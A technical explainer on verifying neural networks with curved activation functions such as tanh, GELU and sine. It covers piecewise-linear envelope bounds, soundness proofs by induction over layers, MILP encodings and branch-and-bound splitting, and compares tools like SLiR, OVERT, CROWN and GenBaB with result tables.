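The proved limit in the second step relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the function never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose the program has computed the function's values at two points. Between them, the function can't rise above a line of slope L from the left point or a line of slope −L from the right point, and these lines form a tent over it. The program evaluates the function at the input below the highest tent's peak, which replaces that tent with two lower ones. It repeats this until the highest peak is within 0.0001 of the function or it reaches 1,000 rounds. The height of the highest peak is a valid limit whenever the program stops.

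SLiR makes the tents lower by treating the chord's slope exactly. The magnitude of GELU's slope is at most about 1.13. When a chord of slope 1 is subtracted from GELU, the standard method adds the two numbers and allows the difference to have any slope from −2.13 to 2.13. SLiR allows only slopes from −2.13 to 0.13, because subtracting the chord lowers every slope by exactly 1. A user can also supply smaller Lipschitz constants for parts of the range where the function is flatter.

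Unlike OVERT's bounds, the envelope may jump where two pieces meet. SLiR uses only the envelope's largest and smallest values after subtracting mz, so the envelope doesn't have to be one continuous formula. One envelope also works for all the neurons in a layer, since it covers the range from the lowest l to the highest u among them.

### Results against other verifiers

The SLiR paper tests convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The task was to prove that no change to the pixels of up to 8/255 of the brightness scale for digits, or 1/255 for photographs, would alter the network's answer. The table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which each tool completed the proof. Swish is the paper's name for SiLU, and LiSHT is the function z·tanh(z). "Tuned" results were obtained after 20 steps of gradient search for each upper and lower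 output bound.

| Tool | GELU, digits | Swish, digits | LiSHT, digits | GELU, photos | Swish, photos | LiSHT, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinSyn | 72 | 76 | – | 20 | 23 | – |
| SOL | 73 | 76 | – | 20 | 24 | – |
| Example-guided | 70 | 74 | 11 | 19 | 23 | 0 |
| α-CROWN, initial lines | 64 | 34 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| α-CROWN, tuned | 70 | 47 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| SLiR, initial lines | 72 | 76 | 81 | 20 | 23 | 0 |
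| SLiR, tuned | 75 | 76 | 86 | 21 | 23 | 0 |
| No counterexample found | 92 | 86 | 95 | 60 | 61 | 56 |

The example-guided tool prepares its lines in advance for inputs between −10 and 10 and uses looser bounds outside that interval. The last row counts the images for which an attack program found no harmful change, so no tool could have proved more images robust.

SLiR's large advantage on LiSHT comes simply from having good lines for that function. On GELU, for which α-CROWN has a hand-made rule, tuned SLiR verifies 75 digits and α-CROWN verifies 70. SOL verifies 73 without tuning. On Swish, tuning SLiR's lines doesn't help, and SOL verifies one more photograph than SLiR.

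The choice of initial lines also matters less once the search has tuned them. On a network with six layers of 500 tanh neurons, SLiR verified 16 images with its initial lines and α-CROWN verified 10. After tuning, the totals were 21 and 20. On a sigmoid network of the same size, the totals were 29 and 27 before tuning and 33 for both tools afterward.

SLiR produced these figures using the exact formulas for the slope equation. With an envelope instead, it still verified 21 images on the tanh network, but took 11,364 seconds instead of 4,953. On the sigmoid network, it verified 31 images instead of 33. The envelope is therefore best kept for functions that have no such formula.

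SLiR usually needs more time than α-CROWN. For GELU on digits, finding the initial lines took SLiR 647 seconds, compared with 6.7 for α-CROWN, because SLiR builds its envelopes and then runs a separate gradient search for small-area lines. Including tuning, SLiR took 5,794 seconds and α-CROWN took 3,488. For GELU on photographs, SLiR was slightly faster, at 17,880 seconds against 19,465. α-CROWN has to break Mish, a function similar to SiLU, into many simple operations, and was much slower on it. On photographs it took 76,707 seconds and proved one image, while SLiR proved 20 in 18,806 seconds.

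The paper also reports tests on the digit networks with parts of SLiR switched off. Replacing the improved tents with the standard method lost at most two proofs on any network. Allowing a wider interval of slopes reduced the LiSHT total from 86 to 79, and the total for another function, LogLog, from 32 to 25. Sensible limits on the slope therefore help the search more than the slightly tighter envelope from the improved tents.

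No tool proved anything for LiSHT on photographs, although the attack found no harmful change for 56 of the images. The paper doesn't explain this result, but one possible reason is the shape of the function. LiSHT has the same value at z and −z, so on a range centred on zero, the two lines with the smallest area between them are both flat. On [−2, 2] they are at heights 0 and 1.93, the same box that interval bound propagation would give. The gradient search can tilt the lower line, but the best upper line stays flat and doesn't reflect how the output changes with the input.

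## Why do sound bounds on each neuron give a sound bound on the whole network?

Each bound so far encloses one activation function over one pre-activation range, but a safety property concerns the network's output, which may be many layers later. A short induction over the layers extends soundness from individual neurons to the whole network, and it requires valid pre-activation ranges as well as sound bounds.

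### The proof, layer by layer

Write a₀ for the input x. Layer k computes the weighted sums z_k = W_k a_{k−1} + b_k and then the outputs a_k = σ(z_k). Call an input together with all the values the network computes from it a true run. The verifier replaces the network with these constraints:

- x lies in the given box;
- z_k = W_k a_{k−1} + b_k, exactly as in the network;
- l_k ≤ z_k ≤ u_k;
- σ_L(z_k) ≤ a_k ≤ σ_U(z_k), where σ_L and σ_U are the neuron's lower and upper bounds.

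Every true run of the network satisfies all of the verifier's constraints, which we can show by induction on the layers. At layer 0 the only constraint is the box, which contains x by assumption. Suppose every true run satisfies the constraints up to layer k − 1. The verifier computes l_k and u_k as bounds on W_k a_{k−1} + b_k over all values that satisfy those constraints. These include the values from any true run, so the run's z_k lies between l_k and u_k. On that range σ_L ≤ σ ≤ σ_U, so the true output σ(z_k) satisfies the constraints at layer k as well.

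The relaxed constraints therefore allow every output the network can produce, and usually some others, so they define an over-approximation of its reachable set.

The proof holds however the verifier finds l_k and u_k, as long as they are true limits. Interval bound propagation gives wide limits with little computation. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to get tighter ones, which is to treat each intermediate layer as the output of a shorter network and bound it first. OVERT applies the same induction over time steps. It needs a range for the state at each step before it can bound the equations of motion, and Sidrane and colleagues obtain that range from the previous step's reachable set.

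The argument is mechanical enough for software to check. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks inside Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and implements interval and CROWN-style bounds on the same definition. When an outside verifier supplies bounds, TorchLean checks them against that definition.

### What one wrong range does

The induction fails if the range [l, u] is too narrow, because σ_L and σ_U are guaranteed to bound σ only on [l, u]. A range that is too wide keeps the result sound but makes it looser.

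Suppose a tanh neuron's weighted sum z runs from 1.8 to 2, but a bug makes the verifier use [0, 1]. The chord on [0, 1] gives the lower bound 0.761z. At z = 1.8 this bound is 1.37, but tanh is always below 1. If the next neuron computes ReLU(1.2 − a), where a is the tanh output, the verifier computes an upper bound below −0.16 for that neuron's weighted sum and replaces the neuron with the constant 0. The true weighted sum is between 0.236 and 0.253, so the neuron is always active. The second neuron's range is therefore wrong too, as is everything the verifier derives from it.

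If the verifier also imposes l ≤ z ≤ u as a constraint, the constraints may have no solution, because no true run satisfies 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 here. A solver searching for a violation would then find none, and the verifier would declare any property proved.

### Keeping both inequalities as constraints

The induction does not require σ, σ_L or σ_U to be increasing. It applies the bounds at the true z_k and treats a_k as a single unknown between them. Similarly, for an equation such as v = sin(x), OVERT keeps one variable v and imposes e_LB(x) ≤ v ≤ e_UB(x).

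Sidrane and colleagues also apply this to longer formulas by naming each intermediate result. Their example is sin(x² + y − log z), with x, y and z each between 1 and 2. OVERT introduces variables for x², log z, the sum inside the sine and the sine itself, and bounds each curved step separately. The induction goes through these variables in order, just as it goes through the layers of a network.

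The sum inside the sine lies between about 1.31 and 6. Over that range the sine rises to 1, falls to −1 and rises again, so a larger sum may give a larger or a smaller result. The bounds are still sound because the solver considers every value of the sum that the earlier constraints allow, including the true one.

### Building an upper and a lower network

Kofnov and colleagues instead compose the bounds into two complete ReLU networks, one never below the original network's output and one never above it. Each is an ordinary function of x, so a user can evaluate it at any input.

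Suppose the previous layer's outputs satisfy a_L(x) ≤ a(x) ≤ a_U(x). A positive weight preserves an inequality and a negative weight reverses it. The largest possible weighted sum therefore takes a_U through the positive weights and a_L through the negative ones:

z_U = Σ(w ≥ 0) w·a_U + Σ(w < 0) w·a_L + b.

Swapping a_U and a_L gives z_L. This is the sign rule, and it ensures that z_L ≤ z ≤ z_U.

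The upper network must then apply σ_U to z_U, because it doesn't compute the true z. Two inequalities justify this:

σ(z) ≤ σ_U(z) ≤ σ_U(z_U).

For the upper network, σ(z) ≤ σ_U(z) because σ_U is an upper bound on σ over [l, u] and z lies in that range. If σ_U never decreases, then σ_U(z) ≤ σ_U(z_U) because z ≤ z_U. For the lower network, σ_L(z_L) ≤ σ_L(z) ≤ σ(z) similarly requires that σ_L never decreases.

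The upper bound can fail when the activation function is not monotone, as with GELU. Suppose the true weighted sum is −2 and its upper bound z_U is −0.75. GELU(−2) is about −0.046 and GELU(−0.75) is about −0.170. An upper envelope within 0.05 of GELU is at most about −0.12 at −0.75, so the upper network would output less than the original.

Forcing the envelope to be non-decreasing would restore soundness, but it would leave a gap between the bounds that adding pieces can't close. On [−2, 0], a non-decreasing upper bound can't go below −0.046 anywhere, and a non-decreasing lower bound can't be above −0.170 at −2, so the two are at least 0.12 apart at −2.

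Kofnov and colleagues handle some functions that rise and fall by breaking them into monotonic steps. They write x² as the square of |x|, where |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the square only increases for non-negative numbers. A product becomes

x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²].

GELU is the product of z and Φ(z), so the same technique should cover it. The resulting bounds would be looser than bounds derived directly for GELU, because they treat z and Φ(z) as if they could vary independently.

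The chain also requires σ_U to be defined at z_U, which could lie outside [l, u] even when z doesn't. The envelopes of Kofnov and colleagues prevent this because their values stay between σ(l) and σ(u). Interval bound propagation computes the next layer's ranges from those same limits, so z_L and z_U stay inside those ranges. CROWN's upper line for tanh on [−π/2, π/2] exceeds the upper limit, reaching 1.189 at π/2, where tanh is 0.917. A verifier that used this line in an upper network would have to cap it at 0.917 or extend the next layer's σ_U beyond u while keeping it nondecreasing.

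Separate upper and lower networks can lose information that shared constraints keep. For example, if a = tanh(x), with x between 0 and π/2, feeds two identical ReLU neurons whose outputs are subtracted, the result is always 0. With shared constraints, both ReLUs receive the same a, so the solver also finds 0. The upper network computes ReLU(a_U) − ReLU(a_L). With OVERT's two pieces per side, a_U and a_L are 0.14 apart at x ≈ 0.794, so the upper network outputs 0.14 there.

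### Back-substitution

Back-substitution applies the sign rule from the output towards the input. Zhang and colleagues prove in the CROWN paper that back-substitution gives valid bounds for a network of any depth.

Suppose the output is a weighted sum Σcᵢσ(zᵢ) + d of the last hidden layer's outputs, and each neuron has an upper line α_U z + γ_U and a lower line α_L z + γ_L. To bound the output from above:

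1. Where cᵢ ≥ 0, replace σ(zᵢ) with the neuron's upper line. Where cᵢ < 0, replace it with the lower line.
2. Write each zᵢ as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collect terms. The coefficient of the previous layer's output a_r becomes Σcᵢαᵢw_ir, where αᵢ is the slope chosen for neuron i and w_ir is the weight from r to i.
3. Repeat with these new coefficients until only the network's inputs remain.

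The final bound has the form p·x + q. Its maximum over a box follows from the signs of the coefficients, as in interval bound propagation. If each input can move by at most ε from its value at the center x₀, the maximum is p·x₀ + εΣ|pᵢ| + q. Swapping the upper and lower lines and taking the minimum gives a lower bound on the output.

The method's strength comes from collecting terms in step 2, because the line chosen for each neuron then depends on its combined coefficient, after the effects of all later paths have partly cancelled. In the example with two identical ReLUs, the weighted sums are never negative, so each ReLU is its own upper and lower line. The coefficient of a is then 1 − 1 = 0, and back-substitution finds the exact answer.

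Back-substitution does not require monotonic activation functions either. It replaces each activation with a line that bounds it at the true value of zᵢ, and it never applies the activation function to an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues assume non-negative slopes to simplify the notation, but they note that the theorem extends to negative slopes, so the lines for GELU can slope downwards.

They also recommend starting from the quantity the proof needs. To prove that the network scores "cat" above "dog", a verifier can subtract the "dog" row of output weights from the "cat" row and bound the difference in scores directly. Bounding the two scores separately would ignore that both come from the same image.

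### A worked example

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two tanh neurons with weighted sums x and 2x, and the output

y = tanh(x) − tanh(2x).

With t = tanh(x), the output is y = −t(1 − t²)/(1 + t²). Its absolute value is largest when t² = √5 − 2, at x ≈ ±0.531, so the true range of y is about −0.300 to 0.300. Because y(−x) = −y(x), every method below gives a symmetric range, so we only need to calculate the upper limit.

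Interval arithmetic puts tanh(x) between −0.762 and 0.762 and tanh(2x) between −0.965 and 0.965. Subtracting one from the other gives an upper limit of 1.726. To reach it, x would have to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other.

For single lines, CROWN's rule gives these bounds on the two ranges, rounded away from the curve:

tanh(z) ≤ 0.8162z + 0.0547 on [−1, 1],

tanh(z) ≥ 0.5816z − 0.1992 on [−2, 2].

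The tanh(x) neuron has coefficient +1 and gets its upper line, while the tanh(2x) neuron has coefficient −1 and gets its lower line. With z = 2x in the lower line,

y ≤ 0.8162x + 0.0547 − (1.1632x − 0.1992) = 0.2539 − 0.3470x.

The maximum is at x = −1 and is below 0.601. Ignoring the sign rule and using upper lines for both neurons would give an upper bound of −0.1445 − 0.3470x, which is false at x = 0, where the bound is −0.1445 but y = 0.

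A different lower line for tanh(2x), 0.4081z − 0.3537, gives a much tighter output bound even though it encloses more area. At z = 2x its slope in x is 0.8162, so the terms in x cancel and y ≤ 0.4084 everywhere. No choice of single lines improves on this by more than rounding, because even the convex hull bounds for the two neurons allow an output of 0.408, at x ≈ −0.509. A tighter bound requires either pieces that make the region non-convex or a split of the input range.

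With the envelopes of Kofnov and colleagues, and the same number of equal subintervals on each side of zero, the upper network is σ_U(x) − σ_L(2x), where each neuron has its own envelope. This function is linear between breakpoints, so its maximum is at a breakpoint or an end of the range. With one subinterval per side, the maximum is at x ≈ −0.443, where the tangents to tanh at −2 and 0 cross below the curve. This gives an upper bound of 0.477 on the output.

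| Bounds on the two neurons | Proved range of y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | ±1.726 |
| CROWN's lines | ±0.601 |
| Envelope, one subinterval per region | ±0.477 |
| Best single lines for this output | ±0.409 |
| Envelope, two subintervals per region | ±0.328 |
| Envelope, four subintervals per region | ±0.311 |
| True range | ±0.300 |

With one subinterval per region, the envelope has four pieces per side but gives a looser bound than the best single lines. Its tangents touch tanh only at −2, 0 and 2, whereas the well-chosen line touches it at −1.02, close to where y is largest. With two subintervals per region, the envelope gains a tangent at −1 and gives a tighter bound than every single-line bound.

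Keeping both inequalities as constraints would give the same three envelope results. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's weighted sum is an exact function of x, so the two ways of composing bounds can differ only in deeper networks.

### Bounding networks that converge to the original

More subintervals brought the proved range closer to the true one, and Kofnov and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers feedforward networks of any size whose activation functions are continuous, never decrease and are differentiable except at isolated points. For any such network Y and any box of inputs, there are upper ReLU networks Ȳₙ that decrease as n grows and lower ReLU networks Y̲ₙ that increase. For every error ε > 0 there is a number N such that, for all n ≥ N and every x in the box,

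0 ≤ Ȳₙ(x) − Y(x) < ε and 0 ≤ Y(x) − Y̲ₙ(x) < ε.

The convergence is uniform, so one N works for the whole box. A verifier needs this because its proof must cover every input in the box.

The proof sketch starts with a single neuron. As the subintervals shrink, the neuron's envelopes converge to the activation function at every point. By Dini's theorem, a monotonic sequence of continuous functions converges uniformly if it converges at every point of a closed, bounded interval to a continuous function. The envelopes preserve each neuron's output range, so the next layer's envelopes remain valid on the ranges already computed, and composing the layers preserves uniform convergence.

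Dini's theorem requires bounds that never get worse as n grows, so each set of cuts must include the previous one. For activation functions with a bounded second derivative, a direct argument avoids this condition and gives a convergence rate. On a subinterval of width h, the tangents at the two endpoints cross within h/2 of one endpoint, so their gap from σ is at most Mh²/8, where M bounds |σ″|. The chord's gap from σ is also at most Mh²/8.

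Schwartz and colleagues add up the neurons' errors layer by layer when they divide pieces among neurons. This sum gives an upper limit on the network's error that falls as 1/n², where n is the number of subintervals per region. In the worked example, the limit is 0.482/n². For n = 1, 2 and 4, the computed range exceeded the true range by 0.176, 0.027 and 0.010, compared with limits of 0.482, 0.121 and 0.031.

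The theorem's guarantee may require many pieces, because the ranges come from interval bound propagation, which tends to overestimate them more in deeper layers. A range twice as wide needs up to twice as many subintervals for the same guarantee.

### What the experiments test

Kofnov and colleagues tried the construction on a tanh network trained on the Iris dataset, which records measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The network takes sepal length and sepal width, each scaled to [0, 1], and has three layers of 12 tanh neurons followed by three linear outputs. They bounded the output for Setosa, first with 5 and then with 10 subintervals per convex or concave region at every neuron. When a neuron's input range includes zero, its upper and lower bounds each have 16 distinct straight pieces with 5 subintervals and 31 with 10. With 10 subintervals, the plotted upper and lower networks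 are nearly indistinguishable from the original.

This supports the theorem, but it is a visual comparison for one output of one network with 36 hidden neurons and two inputs. It gives little indication of how many pieces a larger network would need.

The larger set of results in the same paper concerns a different quantity. Kofnov and colleagues want to know how a network's output is distributed when its inputs are random. The bounding networks help here because whenever Ȳ(x) is at most t, so is Y(x), and whenever Y(x) is at most t, so is Y̲(x). Hence

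P(Ȳ ≤ t) ≤ P(Y ≤ t) ≤ P(Y̲ ≤ t).

They report bounds on such probabilities for three datasets, with an average gap between the upper and lower bounds of 0.00008 to 0.076. Estimates from 100 million random samples often fell outside the bounds. For Iris with one uncertain input and the lower of two levels of missing data, the estimates fell outside at an average of 1,093 of 8,000 grid points.

Every network behind these figures uses ReLU, so the figures do not test the envelopes. The network for the Diabetes dataset has three ReLU layers. For Iris and Wine, Kofnov and colleagues reused the standard ReLU networks that Krapf, Hagn and colleagues (2024) trained for *Piecewise Linear Transformation*, one for each dataset. ReLU is its own upper and lower envelope, so the bounding networks coincide with the original network. The remaining distance between the bounds comes from approximating the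 input distribution. The Iris plot is the paper's only test of the envelopes on a curved activation function.

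## How does a solver use the pieces?

Once every neuron has an envelope, a solver must check whether any values that satisfy all the constraints violate the property. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) puts this question in a standard form by adding a final layer whose output is negative when the property fails, then minimizing that output. If the minimum is positive, the property holds. With envelopes in place of the activation functions, a positive minimum is still a proof, but a negative one may be a false alarm. Only the sign of the minimum matters, so the solver can often stop before finding the exact value.

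### Which half of an envelope is cheap

A linear program handles only convex regions, which contain the whole straight segment between any two of their points. Each linear inequality limits the region to one side of a line, and the region consists of the points that satisfy every inequality.

OVERT's bounds on tanh between −π/2 and 0 show what this means for an envelope. The curve is convex there, so the lower bound consists of tangents. With a for the neuron's output, they are

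a ≥ z and a ≥ 0.159z − 0.668.

Both inequalities hold over the whole segment, so the solver can impose them together. At every z, the higher line is the tighter constraint, and its value is exactly the lower bound. A hundred tangents would work the same way without adding any cases.

The upper bound consists of two chords, a ≤ 0.338z − 0.386 to the left of −0.767 and a ≤ 0.841z to the right. The solver can't impose both inequalities everywhere, because they would exclude true values of tanh. The first would require a ≤ −0.386 at z = 0, where tanh is 0, and the second would require a ≤ −1.321 at z = −π/2, where tanh is −0.917. The solver must apply only the chord for the piece that contains z, and linear constraints on z and a alone cannot express that choice.

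On a concave segment the roles swap:

| Segment | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | any number of tangents, as linear inequalities | one chord as a linear inequality; several chords need a choice of piece |
| Concave | one chord as a linear inequality; several chords need a choice of piece | any number of tangents, as linear inequalities |

If a range contains an inflection point, the solver may have to choose between segments even when each has only one chord, because a tangent that is a valid bound on one segment may be invalid on the other. For example, the tangent to tanh at 0 is an upper bound for positive inputs but not for negative ones.

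### Encoding one ReLU

The usual way to express a choice is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Bunel and colleagues give an encoding by Tjeng and Tedrake for a ReLU with input z, output a and a range [l, u] that contains zero:

- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z;
- a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ);
- δ is 0 or 1.

If δ = 0, the constraints force a = 0 and z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, they force a = z and z ≥ 0. In each case the remaining constraint holds because z lies between l and u.

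A MILP solver usually starts by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. As δ grows, the limit uδ rises and the limit z − l(1 − δ) falls, so a can be largest where they are equal, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). This gives

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the chord of ReLU from l to u. If the relaxed problem doesn't settle the question, the solver fixes some δ to 0 and then to 1, and solves a linear program for each case.

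Tight ranges help in two ways. A ReLU whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no δ. For the others, the relaxed bound is furthest above ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). This is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 5 for [−10, 10]. A loose range therefore makes the solver's first answer worse and usually leads to more splitting.

Planet, an early solver that Bunel and colleagues analyse, solves linear programs layer by layer to get tighter ranges than interval arithmetic gives. OVERT reuses the ranges over which it constructed its bounds.

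### A three-piece bound as a sum of ReLUs

The same encoding handles a bound with any number of pieces once the bound is a sum of ReLUs. Let the breakpoints be x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ, with slope mᵢ on the piece from xᵢ₋₁ to xᵢ, and let y₀ be the height at the left end. The formula of Kofnov and colleagues is then equivalent to

y₀ + m₁·ReLU(z − x₀) + (m₂ − m₁)·ReLU(z − x₁) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁)·ReLU(z − xₙ₋₁).

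Take an upper bound on tanh over [−2, 2] made of the chord from −2 to 0 and the tangents at 0 and 2. The tangents cross at 0.885, and the three slopes are 0.482, 1 and 0.071. The sum is

−0.964 + 0.482·ReLU(z + 2) + 0.518·ReLU(z) − 0.929·ReLU(z − 0.885).

At z = 1.5 this is −0.964 + 1.687 + 0.777 − 0.571 = 0.929, and tanh(1.5) is 0.905.

Of the three ReLUs, only the middle one, where the slope rises from 0.482 to 1, needs a 0/1 variable. The first is never off in this range, so it equals z + 2. The last has a negative coefficient in an upper bound, so the solver can replace it with a variable q that satisfies only q ≥ 0 and q ≥ z − 0.885. A value of q above the true ReLU would lower the limit on a, so it can't allow any output that the exact bound excludes.

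In an upper bound, each breakpoint where the slope rises adds one variable, and breakpoints where it falls add none. The reverse is true in a lower bound. This applies the table's rule to each breakpoint separately.

### OVERT's hat functions

Sidrane and colleagues instead use the weighted sum of tent-shaped functions described earlier, also called hat functions. For the same three-piece bound, the sum is

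−0.964·max(0, −0.5z) + 0.885·max(0, min(1.130z, 0.897(2 − z))) + 0.964·max(0, 0.897(z − 0.885)).

There is no hat at z = 0 because the bound is 0 there. At z = 1.5 the three terms are 0, 0.397 and 0.532, which again add up to 0.929.

This form shows the height at each breakpoint directly, but it contains more operations. A bound with n pieces has n − 1 inner hats, each with a minimum and a maximum, and two end hats, each with one maximum, for a total of 2n operations. If each operation takes a 0/1 variable, the three-piece example needs four variables even though one inner hat is missing, while the economical ReLU sum needs only one.

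The extra variables may slow the solver less than their number suggests. OVERT's bounds replace only the curved functions in the equations of motion, and in experiments by Sidrane and colleagues, solving time depended much more on the 0/1 variables from the ReLU network than on those from the bounds. The researchers could therefore use enough pieces to keep the relative error below 2%. A network with a curved activation function at every neuron would not have this advantage, because most of the variables would then come from the bounds.

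### Why the number of variables is not the whole cost

Two encodings can describe the same bound exactly and still give different results when the solver relaxes their 0/1 variables. In the ReLU sum above, relaxing the middle variable replaces ReLU(z) with its chord (z + 2)/2. At z = 0.885, the solver then allows outputs up to 1.174. The smallest concave function above the three pieces equals only 0.885 there, so a better encoding could give the solver a much tighter relaxation to start from.

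Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, study encodings with the tightest possible relaxation. They use one 0/1 variable per piece, exactly one of which equals 1. They also model the neuron and its incoming weights together, because a relaxation based only on the weighted sum z does not account for which inputs produced it.

The number of inequalities in the tightest relaxation of even a single ReLU neuron can grow as 2^η, where η is the number of nonzero weights, so a neuron with 30 nonzero weights could need about a billion. A solver can instead start with a few inequalities, solve the relaxed problem, and add an inequality only when the solution violates it. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette give a fast way to find such an inequality when every piece has slope 0 or one common slope s, as in ReLU. With n inputs and k pieces, it takes on the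 order of n log n + max(k, n) steps. They extend the method to other piecewise-linear functions and report that it speeds up exact verification and helps verifiers that use only the relaxation prove more true properties.

### One function and an error variable

An envelope needs two piecewise-linear functions per neuron. The alternative that Schwartz and colleagues use, one function g plus an error term, gives the solver an extra variable e:

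a = g(z) + e, with −E ≤ e ≤ E,

where E is the largest distance between g and the activation function.

For tanh on [−π/2, π/2], g can follow OVERT's chords on both halves. The two middle chords have the same slope, so g has three pieces and needs two 0/1 variables. The largest error is 0.044, so the strip has width 0.088 everywhere and an area of 0.28. OVERT's envelope has an area of 0.21, but even a compact encoding, with breakpoints at −0.767, 0 and 0.767, needs three variables. The error form uses one fewer variable here, but its region is about a third larger.

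Because a must equal g(z) + e, the solver has to enforce g exactly, both from above and from below, so the shortcut for breakpoints where the slope falls no longer works. Schwartz and colleagues use one 0/1 variable for each of the k ReLUs in a k-piece function. One of these variables is unnecessary because their formula includes both ReLU(z₁ − z) and ReLU(z − z₁), and the first equals the second minus (z − z₁).

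Their appendix also misprints the constraints for ReLU(z − z₁) and the similar terms, using z and its limits in place of z − z₁ and its limits. In the three-piece example, using these constraints would turn the last term into −0.929·ReLU(z) and lower the upper bound at z = 2 to 0.142, far below tanh(2) = 0.964. The correct constraints for that term use z − 0.885 as the input and [−2.885, 1.115] as its range.

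The error form fits existing tools with little change. Schwartz and colleagues point out that Reluplex and its successor Marabou could treat e as one more bounded variable. Tools based on back-substitution, such as CROWN, would need new code to carry the errors from layer to layer.

### Making pieces only where the proof needs them

All these encodings fix the breakpoints before the search begins, including those of neurons that turn out not to matter. Branch and bound instead starts with one line above and one below each neuron's activation function. If the proof fails, it splits a range in two and draws new lines on each part.

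The network y = tanh(x) − tanh(2x) from the earlier worked example, with x in [−1, 1], shows how this helps. Suppose the property is y < 0.35, which is true but which the best single lines cannot prove, because they give only y ≤ 0.409. Splitting the input at 0 also splits both neurons' ranges:

| Part of the input range | Proved upper limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.005 | proved |
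| −1 to 0 | 0.383 | split again at −0.5 |
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.312 | proved |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.301 | proved |

Two splits complete the proof, and the verifier never refines the right half, where the first lines were already good enough.

Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound, although their designers described them as logic solvers. A branch-and-bound method must choose which case to examine next, how to split it and how to bound the parts. Bunel's team improved these choices and made verification almost 100 times faster than the best earlier method.

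Most later work split only ReLUs, where the split point is easy to choose. After a split at 0, a ReLU is exactly linear on both sides and never needs splitting again. A smooth curve has no such point, so each split brings the lines closer to the curve but never removes the gap. A property that holds only by a tiny margin can therefore require many splits.

### How GenBaB chooses where to split

GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, extends branch and bound to curved activation functions and to operations such as multiplication. It first tries to prove the property with linear bounds alone. If that fails, it keeps a pool of unsettled cases, each with its own set of neuron ranges. It takes a case from the pool, splits one neuron's range [l, u] at a point p, and computes a new bound for each half. It discards each half whose bound proves the property and returns the others to the pool. The search ends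 when the pool is empty or time runs out.

The midpoint is often a poor choice for the split point p. On [0, 4], tanh bends mostly near the left end. With a chord below and a midpoint tangent above on each part, splitting at 2 leaves a total area of 0.59 between the lines. Splitting at 1.28 reduces it to 0.34.

GenBaB builds a table of good split points before verification starts. For each pair of input bounds (l, u) on a fine grid, it stores the split point p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts. During the search, it looks up the nearest pair and uses the stored point, or the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. An imperfect entry makes the lines looser but still valid, because the verifier computes them for the actual ranges.

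A user builds the table once per network, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, 55 for tanh, 82 for GELU and 112 for sine. The approach suits networks that use the same function throughout. Schwartz and colleagues work with networks that learn a different function for each connection. They suggest that their method for placing breakpoints could supply GenBaB with split points.

### How GenBaB chooses the neuron

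Computing the new bound for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it:

1. During the first attempt at a proof, it saves an upper and a lower linear bound on each candidate neuron's weighted sum, written in terms of the network's input.
2. For each candidate split, it draws the new lines on both halves and updates the output bound only as far back as that neuron. The later layers keep their old lines.
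3. It then inserts the saved bounds, which lead straight to the input, and evaluates the result on the input box.

Shi and colleagues call this rule Bound Propagation with Shortcuts. GenBaB uses the estimates to split the neuron with the largest estimated improvement. An older rule for ReLU networks stops one layer further back and discards the remaining linear terms, so its estimates are cruder. A bad estimate slows the solver down but can't produce a false proof.

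### Results by activation function

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 images with pixel changes of up to 1/255. They trained the networks to resist such changes, because proofs for ordinarily trained networks succeed only for much smaller changes. They removed images that CROWN could already verify and images for which an attack found a harmful change. The table gives the number of proofs among 100 of the remaining images, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. A 4×100 network has four layers of 100 neurons. "Basic splitting" uses the older rule for choosing neurons and always splits at the midpoint.

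| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | With the new neuron rule | With stored split points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×200 | 2 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
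| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

The largest gain is on the 4×100 sine network, from 4% to 60%. Nearly all of that gain comes from choosing the right neuron, since basic splitting reaches only 9%. The stored split points add four proofs on this network and at most one on any sigmoid or tanh network. They help most on GELU, where they add eight proofs on the smallest network. On the largest GELU network, the full method does no better than basic splitting.

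Splitting also helps less as networks grow. On eight ordinarily trained sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits, it verified more images on six, adding at most nine out of 100. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the harder images were too loose for splitting to fix.

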